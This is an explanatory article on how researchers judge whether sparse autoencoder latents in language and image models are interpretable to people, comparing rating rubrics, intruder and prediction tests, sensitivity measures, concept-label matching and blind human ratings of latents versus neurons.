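# Measuring how interpretable sparse dictionary latents are to people

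## What is a dictionary latent, and why ask people to judge it?

A dictionary latent is a pattern in a neural network's internal activity that a second, smaller network, usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE), has learned to detect. Most papers call latents "features". The patterns the second network learns from one layer make up a dictionary, which may hold a few thousand latents or many millions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks compute their outputs, train dictionaries because they expect a single latent to be easier for a person to understand than one of the network's own units. Because that expectation is partly about what people can understand, testing it requires human judges or a substitute for them.

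The approach drew wide attention when Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied it to a very small language model in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). It remains in use. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describe sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool, and Neuronpedia, an open-source site where anyone can browse latents, lists dictionaries for recent models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5.

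### Activations, neurons and polysemanticity

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called an activation. A neuron is one position in that list. If every neuron responded to only one thing, interpreting a network would be tedious but simple, because we could look up what each neuron responds to and check whether it is on.

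Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. A neuron in the image model Inception v1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* traces observations of polysemantic neurons through a decade of work on vision and language models, including a 2020 study of a small language model whose neurons each fired on an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns.

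The usual explanation is superposition. Suppose a layer has 512 neurons and the text it processes contains several thousand concepts, most of them rare. The network can represent each concept with its own direction, meaning a particular mixture of neurons, instead of its own neuron. The directions overlap, but few concepts appear at once, so they rarely interfere much with each other. The activity of a single neuron is then a jumble of all the concepts whose mixtures include it.

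Superposition can't be the only cause of polysemantic neurons, though. Bricken and colleagues give a toy case with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only in situation A, the model predicts the next token perfectly in A and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. The second loss is lower, so training favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition. The same team also trained models whose neurons mostly fired one at a time, and found that those neurons were polysemantic too.

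Results from 2026 have made neurons look better than they did in 2023. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about a hundred neurons were enough to control how a model matches verbs to subjects, and that neurons describe the model's computation as sparsely as SAE latents do. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) isolated six neurons that together steer a model towards a word beginning with a vowel after "an". It also cites a proposal that much apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons generalising across related patterns that an observer may mistake for unrelated ones.

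*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) has the most useful of these results for anyone designing a rating study. It compares neurons with the latents of transcoders, which are closely related to SAEs, by testing how well a judge can tell one unit's examples from another's. Neurons scored about as well as latents on each unit's strongest examples, but the neurons' scores dropped noticeably when the examples came from the whole range of activations. Whether a neuron looks muddled therefore depends a good deal on which of its examples a judge sees.

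### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation and rebuilds it as a weighted sum of a few directions. Bricken and colleagues write it as

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here **x** is the activation, **b** is a constant offset, **d**ᵢ is the direction of latent *i*, and *f*ᵢ(**x**) is how strongly that latent is active on this input. This strength is never negative, and it is zero for nearly all latents. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) gives an idealised example in which a model answers a question about *A Midsummer Night's Dream* and the active latents might stand for Shakespeare, literature and nature.

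The SAE's encoder computes the values *f*ᵢ from the activation, and its decoder holds the directions. Training adjusts both to reduce the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, along with a penalty on the sum of the latents' activation values. The penalty keeps most latents at zero. In the 2023 work, the layer had 512 neurons, the main dictionary had 4,096 latents, and training used 8 billion activations.

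The standard measure of sparsity is L0, which *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) defines as the average number of latents active on an input. An L0 of 50 means that about fifty latents, out of perhaps a hundred thousand, account for a typical activation. Training can't reduce L0 directly because a count has no useful slope for the training algorithm to follow, so the penalty applies to the activation values instead. The SAE in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) doesn't need this penalty because it keeps only the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero. Whoever trains it therefore chooses the number of active latents in advance.

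Some latents never fire. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it does not fire for 10 million tokens. By that standard, 7% of the 16 million latents in their largest dictionary, trained on OpenAI's GPT-4, were dead. In an earlier Anthropic dictionary of 34 million latents, only 12 million were alive. The share that fires also depends on the text. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, 2025) ran a dictionary of 131,000 latents over 10 million tokens of web text and found that 15% never fired. On text closer to the dictionary's training data, the figure was 1%.

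Studies usually leave out dead latents, which matters when reading an average rating. Bricken and colleagues dropped 168 dead latents before rating any, along with 292 that fired on fewer than one token in a million. They reported informally that almost none of the very rare latents made sense.

### What a judge sees

People judge a latent from a dashboard, a page that summarises its behaviour, rather than from the list of numbers that defines its direction. The main part of the dashboard is a set of text snippets in which colour marks the tokens where the latent is active. In the interface that Bricken and colleagues built, each snippet shows one token with four tokens on either side, and the snippets come from several levels of activation, from the strongest to the faintest. A second part lists the tokens that become more or less likely to come next when the latent is active. Dashboards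 also give the firing rate, which is the share of tokens on which the latent is active.

One latent on Neuronpedia, from a dictionary for Google's Gemma 2, concerns the word "dashboard". It promotes "Dashboard", "dashboards" and "DASH", the strongest with a weight of 2.17. The tokens it suppresses include "wine" and "bite", with weights around −0.3, and look like noise. It fires on 0.003% of tokens. Language models wrote the two explanations on its page. One is "dashboard"; the other is "references to a dashboard interface or related components in code", which is narrower and may or may not be right.

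Another Neuronpedia page shows a latent that fires about 240 times as often, on 0.717% of tokens. Its snippets mention Dankook University, the footballer Park Eun-Seon and a rice-cake dish, and the latent promotes "Koreans" and "Seoul". A judge has to decide whether "Korean names and places" covers all of these, and whether giving such a broad description counts as understanding the latent.

### A clear latent and a muddled neuron

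The best-documented easy case is a latent for Arabic script in the dictionary of Bricken and colleagues. Only 0.13% of the training tokens are in Arabic script, but they make up 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires. That share rises with activation strength, from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when its activation exceeds 5. The tokens the latent promotes most are also Arabic characters and the fragments the model combines to form them.

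Even this latent does not fire on some instances of the prefix "al-" (the Arabic "the"), where a different Arabic latent fires instead. So "fires on Arabic script" describes very well when the latent is on, but is a somewhat less reliable guide to when it is off. Its weak activations are even harder to interpret, although they also have less effect on what the model predicts.

Now take the neuron whose activity most resembles this latent's. It responds to a mixture of languages other than English, with Arabic as a thin sliver, and many of the tokens it promotes are Russian or Korean. A generous judge might write "non-English text" and move on. A strict one would say that the neuron lumps together scripts with nothing in common. (The neuron for citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean gives even the generous judge nothing to write.)

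A program can recognise Arabic script from its character codes, so the percentages above needed no human rater. Bricken and colleagues chose Arabic script partly for that reason, and they point out that most latents can't be checked this way. For example, one of their latents seems to respond to text about fantasy games, and nobody has a formula for recognising such text.

### Why training measures cannot replace a judge

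Reconstruction error and L0 are easy to compute, but they aren't guaranteed to track how understandable a dictionary is. The training objective doesn't measure whether people can understand the latents. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case of an autoencoder with unlimited latents, only one of which is active at a time. It could give every possible activation its own latent, achieving perfect reconstruction with the lowest possible L0, but its latents would be, in their words, "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

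Real dictionaries are far from that extreme, so the two measures may still be useful guides in practice. But when Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to measure whether an SAE was working, the first one they tried, based on the total information in the dictionary and the data, did not generally match their own sense of which latents were interpretable. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report L0 and a measure of reconstruction quality, but they note that these do not give the full picture and turn to human raters. They also write that a learned latent is "not necessarily interpretable".

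Human judgement is slow, however. For the blind ratings of 2023, one member of the team scored 412 slices of the activation spectrum, drawn from 162 latents and neurons. At five minutes each, rating the 16 million latents of the GPT-4 dictionary would take one full-time rater more than six hundred years. Neuronpedia now lets users search more than 50 million latents and other directions.

Language models have taken over most of this work from people because they are cheap. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing explanations for a million latents at about $200. In their pipeline, a second model then scores each explanation by testing it on new text. These scores are useful only to the extent that they agree with human ratings, so people still need to rate at least a small sample to check them.

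### Chance level and rank correlation

Many tests of interpretability have a right answer, and a judge who understands nothing will still guess it sometimes. The chance level is how often that happens, which is 50% with two options and 20% with five. An accuracy of 55% is therefore poor with two options but impressive with five.

A judge can also beat chance while being wrong most of the time. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model that predicts protein structure, uses a test in which the judge must find the one item out of five that does not belong. Succeeding in 19 of 54 trials, or 35%, is better than luck would plausibly allow. The study counts a latent as interpretable only if the judge succeeds in at least 50% of trials. It also reports a looser criterion, doing statistically significantly better than chance, which 61 of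 its 141 latents meet.

Rank correlation answers a different need: checking whether two sets of scores put the same items in the same order. The common version, Spearman's, replaces each score with its rank and computes

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *n* is the number of items and *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks (the formula assumes no ties). Identical orders give 1, exactly reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give something near 0. If two judges rank four latents and disagree only about which of the top two comes first, the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ is 0.8.

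Bricken and colleagues used rank correlation to compare a latent's true activations with those that a language model predicted from an explanation, over 540 tokens per latent. Because only the order counts, the model did not have to predict the scale of the activations. But ranks also hide the size of any difference, so a judge who finds one latent barely clearer than the next produces the same ranks as a judge who finds it vastly clearer.

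## What do studies mean when they call a latent interpretable?

Researchers who call a latent interpretable may mean any of at least five things, and a latent can be interpretable in one sense but not in another. Rajamanoharan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was no consensus on how to measure interpretability. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, still found only weak agreement about which benchmarks to use.

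### Five working definitions

By the simplest definition, a latent is interpretable if a rater can state an explanation of its behaviour. Rajamanoharan and colleagues asked raters to look for an explanation of each latent's behaviour, particularly on its strongest examples, write down any they found, and mark the latent "Yes", "Maybe" or "No". *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a similar procedure, in which two raters looked for a "clear explanation" of each latent using its top 20 examples.

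In *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), raters saw examples from the whole activation spectrum and judged whether a latent was "mostly monosemantic", meaning that it mostly had one meaning. A latent with two clear meanings has an explanation but isn't monosemantic, so the same rater could reasonably answer yes when asked whether it has an explanation and no when asked whether it is monosemantic.

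A rubric scores parts of the rater's judgement separately and adds up the points. Bricken and colleagues' 2023 rubric gives points for the rater's confidence in an explanation, how consistently the examples fit it, and how specific it is, among other things. The points for specificity are meant to keep explanations like "English text", which would fit every example of many latents, from scoring well.

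Paulo and Belrose count a latent as interpretable if a person can intuitively understand its meaning and so tell activating examples from non-activating ones. This definition doesn't require an explanation of the latent. They measure interpretability with an intruder test, in which the odd one out is a snippet that does not activate the latent. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* uses the same odd-one-out task on a protein model.

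In prediction tests, a second judge, usually a language model, reads the explanation and predicts when the latent will fire. In simulation, the judge predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token. Detection is easier because the judge only decides whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, the judge decides whether it fires on a particular highlighted token. The strictest test would be to replace the latents' real activations with predicted ones while the model runs and see whether the model still works. Paulo and Belrose tried this in earlier work, with mostly negative results.

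Under the last definition, a latent is interpretable if it matches a concept people have already annotated. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) define interpretability as the degree to which latents align with human-understandable concepts and measure it with existing labels on photographs, so nobody has to look at the latent.

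### "The" in mathematical prose

A latent might fire on the word "the" in mathematical writing. Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary has a similar latent, and one of their larger dictionaries has over a hundred that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts.

A rating alone doesn't show which pattern the rater saw in a latent. A rater who has to state an explanation will probably write "'the' in maths" and tick "Yes", but one who writes "mathematics" will tick "Yes" too. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) asked crowdworkers to rate latents from 0 to 100 and noticed that the workers often labelled a latent by its topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooked a grammatical pattern such as "plural nouns".

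The rubric should catch that mistake, since "mathematics" fits badly with a latent that ignores nearly every mathematical word. It may also take points off the correct explanation. The real latent fires most strongly on "the" but also on words like "special" and "this". All of these words tend to come just before a noun phrase, and the latent makes the model more likely to predict nouns such as "denominator". A rater who sees only the snippets cannot see this effect on predictions, so the latent looks inconsistent.

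Whether the latent passes a recognition test depends on what text the judge has to distinguish its examples from. A judge can rule out a recipe by its subject matter, but many judges would have to guess if the alternative were "the" in a physics paper.

Prediction similarly depends on the task. Nearly every mathematical passage contains "the", so in detection the wrong explanation ("mathematics") does about as well as the right one. Fuzzing distinguishes the two explanations because the judge has to decide about one word at a time.

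Annotation gives the harshest verdict. Suppose people have labelled 10,000 tokens, of which 1,000 are in mathematical text and 600 are the word "the", with 60 tokens in both groups. The latent fires on exactly those 60. Klotz and colleagues score a match with

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where *P* (precision) is the share of the latent's firings that carry the label, and *R* (recall) is the share of labelled cases on which the latent fires. Against the label "mathematics", *P* is 1 and *R* is 0.06, which gives an F₁ of 0.11. Against "the", *R* is 0.10 and F₁ is 0.18. The latent is flawless, but its best score is 0.18 out of 1 because nobody labelled the combination.

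### Easy to recognise, hard to name

A latent might fire on scenes a Dutch speaker would call *gezellig*. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) uses the noun, *gezelligheid*, as an example of a concept that English has no single word for. It means roughly warmth and cosiness in company. The latent would fire on friends lingering over a board game and on a packed café on a wet night, but not on someone alone under a blanket.

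After a few examples, most English speakers could probably pick out the next one, so the latent does well on recognition. Asked to explain it, they might write "cosiness" and tick "Maybe". On the rubric, the latent gets full points for consistency, since every example on the page is cosy, but loses some for confidence and specificity. It does worse on prediction, because a second judge given only the word "cosiness" will wrongly expect it to fire on the blanket. Matching the latent to a dataset label would probably fail too, since no dataset is likely to have *gezelligheid* among its labels.

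A Dutch rater would describe the latent in one word and tick "Yes", and a second judge who also knew Dutch would make good predictions from that word. The latent is the same whoever rates it, so those scores partly measure the rater's vocabulary.

A latent can also have a good explanation but be hard for people to recognize. Bricken and colleagues found three latents in one dictionary that fire on base64, a way of writing any data as a string of letters, digits and two symbols. Two were fairly straightforward, with one preferring letters and the other digits. The third had no obvious rule until they noticed that it responded particularly to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. It seems to fire on base64 that encodes ordinary text. A judge with a decoding program could use this short, precise description to predict when the latent fires. But hardly anyone could apply it by eye,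 so the latent would do badly on a recognition test with other base64 strings as the alternatives.

### Does a meaning have to fit in a sentence?

Paulo and Belrose argue that a latent can be interpretable without a written explanation. The choice of prompt, model and examples used to write an explanation can affect its score, so a low score may reflect a poor explanation of a clear latent. They also reject the idea that an interpretable latent must have a meaning people can put succinctly into words. In their intruder experiment, people's scores correlated at only 0.50 with detection scores for the same latents, and at 0.69 with fuzzing scores, so the choice of definition changes which latents look interpretable.

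The experiment supports the practical point better than the philosophical one, because someone who finds the intruder may well be silently putting the pattern into words. A high score shows that nobody had to write the meaning down, but not that it can't be written down.

Some independent evidence suggests that written explanations lose information. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model read a latent's activating examples and write new texts like them. In preliminary experiments, adding a machine-written description of the latent made the new texts less likely to activate it, which they attributed to descriptions that were sometimes too general and imprecise. Hewitt and colleagues mention that researchers extracted chess concepts from the program AlphaZero that human players lacked and had no established terms for, then successfully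 taught them to four top grandmasters.

The reason to require a description in words is clearest when someone wants to use a latent. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept, and it specifies concepts with natural-language descriptions. Its aim is to use dictionaries to answer questions such as "What concepts predict engagement on news headlines?" A latent that people can recognise but not describe does not answer that question. Written descriptions also reveal disagreements that would otherwise go unnoticed, since two raters may both find the intruder by using different patterns.

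Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing new words for the concepts that machines use. They attribute the slogan "We can't understand what we can't describe" to people who think our existing vocabulary is good enough. They grant that a long description may exist for any concept, but argue that long descriptions are clumsy to think and talk with. Without the word "house", we would have no "houseboat" or "courthouse". They add that familiar words encourage people to see the meaning they hope to find. Researchers at OpenAI once found a "sentiment neuron", and the name suggests that it tracks what people mean by sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept something like "sentiment-M", as a reminder that it probably differs from ours in ways nobody has yet worked out.

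Recognition is the better test of the latent itself, because a clumsy explanation can't lower the score. But passing it doesn't give a researcher a description to search for, report or dispute.

### Sensitivity

A latent can have a clear meaning and still fail to activate on many texts that fit it. Bricken and colleagues distinguish specificity (when the latent is on, the context is usually present) from sensitivity (when the context is present, the latent is usually on). They focus mostly on specificity, because polysemantic neurons lack it. Dashboards have the same emphasis, since a page of activating examples shows the texts a latent fires on but omits those it should have fired on and didn't.

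Tian and colleagues measured sensitivity without using explanations. For each latent, they took the ten snippets that activated it most strongly in 2 million tokens of text and sampled five more activating snippets, giving more weight to stronger activations. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote ten new texts with the same properties as the snippets, and the latent's sensitivity is the fraction of these texts that activate it. For example, if the snippets all mention watermelons, the new texts should too, and a latent that activates on seven of the ten has a sensitivity of 0.7.

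They first applied this to a dictionary of about a million latents for Google's Gemma 2 2B. Most latents scored well. But of the 1,347 with a model-generated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Tian and colleagues describe this as "many" interpretable latents with poor sensitivity, though it is about 6%. Interpretability and sensitivity had a correlation of only 0.24 across the latents they tested, so a latent's interpretability score is a poor guide to its sensitivity.

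To check whether the language model had written bad imitations, annotators compared new texts with a latent's real activating examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the latent as "indistinguishable" from the real examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. They judged only one of the 62 failed texts to be unrelated. The imitations seem to have been good, though the sample is small and at least one of the researchers helped with the annotation.

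Some failures may not be faults in the latent. If a language model were given the base64 latent's examples and wrote new base64 at random, the results would look right to almost anyone, but the latent would correctly not activate on most of them. This method will count a latent as insensitive when it depends on a distinction that people can't see.

Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, falling from between 0.92 and 0.94 for those with 65,000 latents to between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. Sensitivity also fell with size in all seven types of autoencoder that Tian and colleagues tested on a smaller scale. One known cause is absorption, in which a general latent stops firing wherever a more specialised one fires instead. For example, a "mathematics" latent might not fire on algebra because the dictionary also has an "algebra" latent.

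These averages cover only the latents that passed two filters. A latent had to fire often enough to supply 15 snippets, and it had to keep firing on at least 90% of them after Tian and colleagues shortened them to about twenty tokens. The filters removed 51% of latents at the smaller size and 79% at the larger, and those that remained are probably simpler and more common than the rest. The exact size of the drop is therefore uncertain, and 0.85 is not a reliable estimate of the sensitivity of a typical latent in a very large dictionary.

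### Several clear meanings

Most of these definitions assume that a latent has one meaning. Peng and colleagues would not call a latent with three obvious meanings interpretable, since they require a single concept. It could still count as interpretable under the prediction definition, because a description like "dates, or Korean text, or recipes" could predict its activations very well. It might pass or fail an intruder test, depending on whether the genuine examples happened to share a meaning.

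*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that allows a unit to have several meanings. PRISM takes 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of a unit's activations, sorts them into five clusters by similarity and has a language model describe each cluster. It then measures polysemanticity by how similar the five descriptions are on average. If they all mention units of time, for example, the unit probably has one meaning. An earlier project had marked one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic, but PRISM's descriptions of it included quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

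To test a description, the team had a language model write texts on the described subject and compared the unit's activations on those texts with its activations on unrelated ones. The score is the probability that a text on the subject activates the unit more strongly than an unrelated text, so 0.5 is chance. For GPT-2 XL neurons, the best of the five descriptions averaged 0.85, against 0.64 for an older method that writes a single description. Some of that gap comes from having five attempts, since the best of five averaged 0.65 even when the team gave neurons descriptions that belonged to other neurons. The 0.85 is still clearly better than this fairer baseline.

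For latents, extra descriptions didn't help. The best of five descriptions scored 0.57 for a GPT-2 Small dictionary, the same as a rival method with one description, and 0.54 for a Gemma 2 dictionary, where the rival scored 0.58. Yet the Gemma latents had the most similar descriptions of any units in the study, which suggests that they were the most monosemantic. Kopf and colleagues conclude that neurons gave more reliable interpretations than latents. This may underrate latents, because the formula as written counts a tie as a failure, and a latent that is off for both texts produces a tie. Neurons are rarely exactly zero, so they would seldom tie.

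In PRISM's human check, one team member labelled the clusters for six units and rated how varied the clusters were. The ratings agreed well with the automatic measure, but six units are too few to establish much. PRISM's more useful contribution is to treat the number of meanings a unit has separately from how clear each meaning is, whereas a single "interpretable" score combines the two.

### Matching latents to labelled concepts

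Klotz and colleagues worked with image models, where large sets of human labels already exist. One of their datasets has bird photographs with 312 labelled attributes, such as bill shape and breast pattern, and the other has everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. For each attribute, they looked for the latent whose activity best matched the label. Because a dictionary often spreads one concept over several latents, they also tested groups of up to three latents, counting a group as active when any member fired. A larger dictionary is more likely to contain a good match by chance, so they subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size.

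A latent can match an attribute well only because of a coincidence in the data. When the team looked up the latent that best matched "sports ball", the four images that activated it most strongly all showed tennis, and one had no visible ball. To catch such cases, they made pairs of images that differ in one attribute. An image-editing model changed a bird's plain breast to a spotted one, or removed an umbrella from a street scene, and left everything else unchanged. A latent that represents the ball should switch off when the ball is removed, while a tennis latent would stay on. After a classifier and people checked the pairs, the team kept 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 scene pairs, though they estimate that up to about 10% of the bird pairs that the classifier passed may be faulty.

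The two tests give different results for large dictionaries. Klotz and colleagues trained dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 latents. For autoencoders that keep a fixed number of latents active on each image, the match with the bird labels improved up to 2,048 latents, but the score on the image pairs peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. On everyday scenes, three of the four autoencoder types also scored worse on the image pairs at the largest sizes, even though their match with the labels held steady or improved. The team therefore recommends moderate dictionary sizes.

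That advice may not apply widely. The decline was milder with a second image model, and on the bird pairs one type of autoencoder scored best with the largest dictionaries. On the bird photographs, two of the four types also became worse at reconstructing new images as they grew. The team interprets this as overfitting, so the dataset may have been too small for them. The two studies' results agree in direction, but 4,096 latents is very few compared with the million-latent dictionary that Tian and colleagues tested.

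The bigger limitation is the list of labels. A concept missing from the list can't match anything, however clear it would be to a person. Three of the four top images for "orange upperparts" showed birds that were orange underneath. The latents had apparently detected orange plumage, but the bird labels divide colour by body part, so these images counted as errors. For "striped breast", the latents seemed to be right and some of the labels wrong.

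This is awkward because, according to Peng and colleagues, dictionaries are most useful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for. One of their examples is a latent for speeches in the US Congress that criticise Congress for doing nothing. The concept is easy to understand once pointed out, but few people would have included it in a list of labels written in advance.

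## Do blind raters find latents easier to interpret than neurons?

A person who rates a latent can describe any pattern they notice, including one that nobody thought to put on a list of labels, but the result depends on the person. In two studies, from 2023 and 2024, people rated latents and neurons on the same scale, and latents scored much higher in both. The size of the difference is less certain because one study had a single rater, the other recruited from a narrow group, and it varied a lot with how the researchers chose the units.

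### The first blind ratings covered only neurons

The blind-rating design comes from a study that did not use dictionaries. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a change to a language model's architecture would make its neurons easier to understand. The change, called SoLU, multiplies each neuron's value by a share between 0 and 1, with nearly all of the total going to the largest values in the layer. Four neurons with values of 4, 1, 4 and 1 end up at roughly 2, 0, 2 and 0. A concept spread thinly over many neurons almost disappears, so training should favor representing important concepts with their own neurons.

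Three members of the team rated 660 neurons without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, the rater spent one or two minutes looking for a theme in about 20 passages on which the neuron fired strongly. The neuron passed if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest firings. In models of up to 40 layers, about 35% of ordinary neurons passed, compared with about 60% of SoLU neurons. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the figures were 33% and 42%. The team suggested that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated ideas, which a rater can't work out in two minutes.

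One of the three raters was stricter about ordinary neurons, passing about 20% of them while the other two passed about 40%. All three passed about 60% of the SoLU neurons, so the improvement was about 40 percentage points for the strict rater and 20 for the others. When the raters discussed this afterwards, the strict rater seemed to have been less willing to ignore weak activations.

The strict rater may have been right. In a note added after publication, Elhage and colleagues wrote that they had become more pessimistic about their measure, because a neuron's strongest examples only show whether it has one meaning when it fires strongly. SoLU had made the models perform worse, so the team added a step that rescales the layer's values, which can bring suppressed concepts back. One author then sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", and found that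 many more of its weak activations were unrelated to either word after the rescaling step than before it. The check was informal, and the author knew which examples were which. SoLU neurons may therefore have looked clean partly because the other concepts had moved to weak activations, which the raters didn't examine.

### The 2023 rubric, step by step

Bricken and colleagues designed their comparison of latents and neurons to avoid this weakness. They divided each unit's activation spectrum, from zero to its maximum, into 11 intervals of equal width and scored intervals separately. Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, did the rating without knowing whether each unit was a latent or a neuron. He had also written the rubric with a colleague, Nick Turner. He scored 412 intervals from 162 units, an average of about 2.5 per unit.

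The table lists the six steps of the rubric, with three illustrative sets of marks that are not Jermyn's. The first two sets are for a latent that responds to DNA sequences (long runs of the letters A, C, G and T). All ten random examples of its strongest activations were DNA, and the tokens it promotes most are fragments such as "AGT" and "GCC". It also fires on the "'-" in "5'-TCT", where "5'" marks one end of a DNA strand. This activation fits the DNA interpretation because DNA comes next, but a rater who didn't know the notation would take marks off.

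The third set is for a neuron that responds to base64, but also to code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses. The tokens it promotes are mainly filename endings.

| Step | Marks available | DNA latent, strong activations | DNA latent, weak activations | Base64 neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Form an interpretation from the activating tokens in all intervals and the tokens the unit promotes | none | "DNA" | "DNA" | "computer text" |
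| 2. Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 3. How well the highlighted tokens fit it | 0–5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4. How well the promoted tokens fit it | 0–3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 5. If some promoted tokens don't fit, whether their strength clearly separates them from those that do | 0–1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6. How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 14 at most | 14 | 12 | 6 |

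The marks available add up to 15, but a unit can score at most 14. If all its promoted tokens fit, it gets full marks at step 4 and so can't earn any at step 5.

The median latent interval scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, which meant Jermyn could not form any hypothesis about what the neuron represented. The team judged, "very subjectively", that latents scoring above 8 were quite interpretable.

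A median of 0 requires only half of the neurons to score 0, so it is compatible with the 2022 finding that about a third of ordinary neurons pass a quick inspection. The rubric also penalizes units with several meanings. A rater looking for one interpretation might give the neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text the same 0 as a neuron with no pattern.

### What the marks reward

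Confidence, promoted tokens and specificity are properties of the whole unit, so presumably only the marks at step 3 change much from one interval to the next. If so, intervals from the same unit share up to 9 of their 14 marks, and 412 intervals contain much less information than 412 separate units would. An interval could also score 9, and so count as quite interpretable, if none of its highlighted tokens fitted the interpretation but it got full marks for everything else.

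Steps 4 and 5 reward a unit's effect on the model's output, which many people wouldn't count as part of interpretability. The effect is worth including because an SAE is trained only on activations, with no information about how the rest of the model uses them. If a latent that fires on DNA also makes DNA tokens more likely, the model is probably using that direction to predict DNA, and the SAE hasn't merely picked up a regularity in the text.

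These steps are a weaker check on the interpretation than they look, though. The rater reads the promoted tokens before forming the interpretation, so the two will tend to agree. In step 3, the rater scores the interpretation against the same examples used to form it, so a plausible but invented theme can still score well. A tougher test would hold some examples back, as the same team did when it had the language model Claude predict activations on text it had not seen. Latents also scored better than neurons in that test.

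The output marks also make the rubric hard to reuse on deeper models. In a one-layer model, a latent affects next-token prediction almost directly, so its promoted tokens are easy to work out. A latent in the middle of a deep network may act mainly through later layers, so a rater may learn very little from its promoted tokens.

None of this accounts for the result. The neurons in this model also act almost directly on the output, so they had the same chance to score on the output steps. Those steps are worth at most 3 marks, and subtracting 3 from a typical latent interval still leaves 9.

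### Weak activations were less consistent

Examples from the higher intervals fitted Jermyn's interpretations better than examples from the lower ones. Bricken and colleagues accept that this may mean the latents are not quite right. For example, the model might have a direction for DNA, and the SAE might have learned one at a slight angle to it. Real DNA would still activate the latent strongly, but the learned direction would also overlap a little with some unrelated concepts. These would activate the latent weakly and so appear among the examples from the lower intervals.

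Rating equal intervals makes this visible but may also understate it. If 9,000 of a latent's 10,000 firings fall in the lowest of eleven intervals, a rater who samples the intervals evenly could find the other ten clear and still not understand 90% of the firings. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* makes a similar criticism of Anthropic's 2024 follow-up study, which displayed examples from evenly spaced intervals instead of deciles (tenths of the activations). It suggests printing the share of activations next to each interval, so that readers would know whether they were looking at 40% of a latent's firings or 0.4%.

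Equal intervals can also be justified, because strong activations change the model's predictions more, so understanding them matters more. Whether a rater should weight examples by how often they occur or by how much they affect the model depends on what the rating is for. For example, someone who wants to use a latent as an alarm that goes off whenever the latent is active should worry about the 9,000 weak firings.

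### One rater, who may have guessed

Jermyn helped write the paper and the rubric, and the scores reflect only his standards. In the 2022 ratings, all three raters agreed on which kind of neuron was clearer, but one found a gap twice as large as the others did. A difference as large as that between 0 and 12 would therefore probably remain with a different rater. The typical latent's score of 12 out of 14 is less certain, because it depends on one person's idea of "confident" and "specific".

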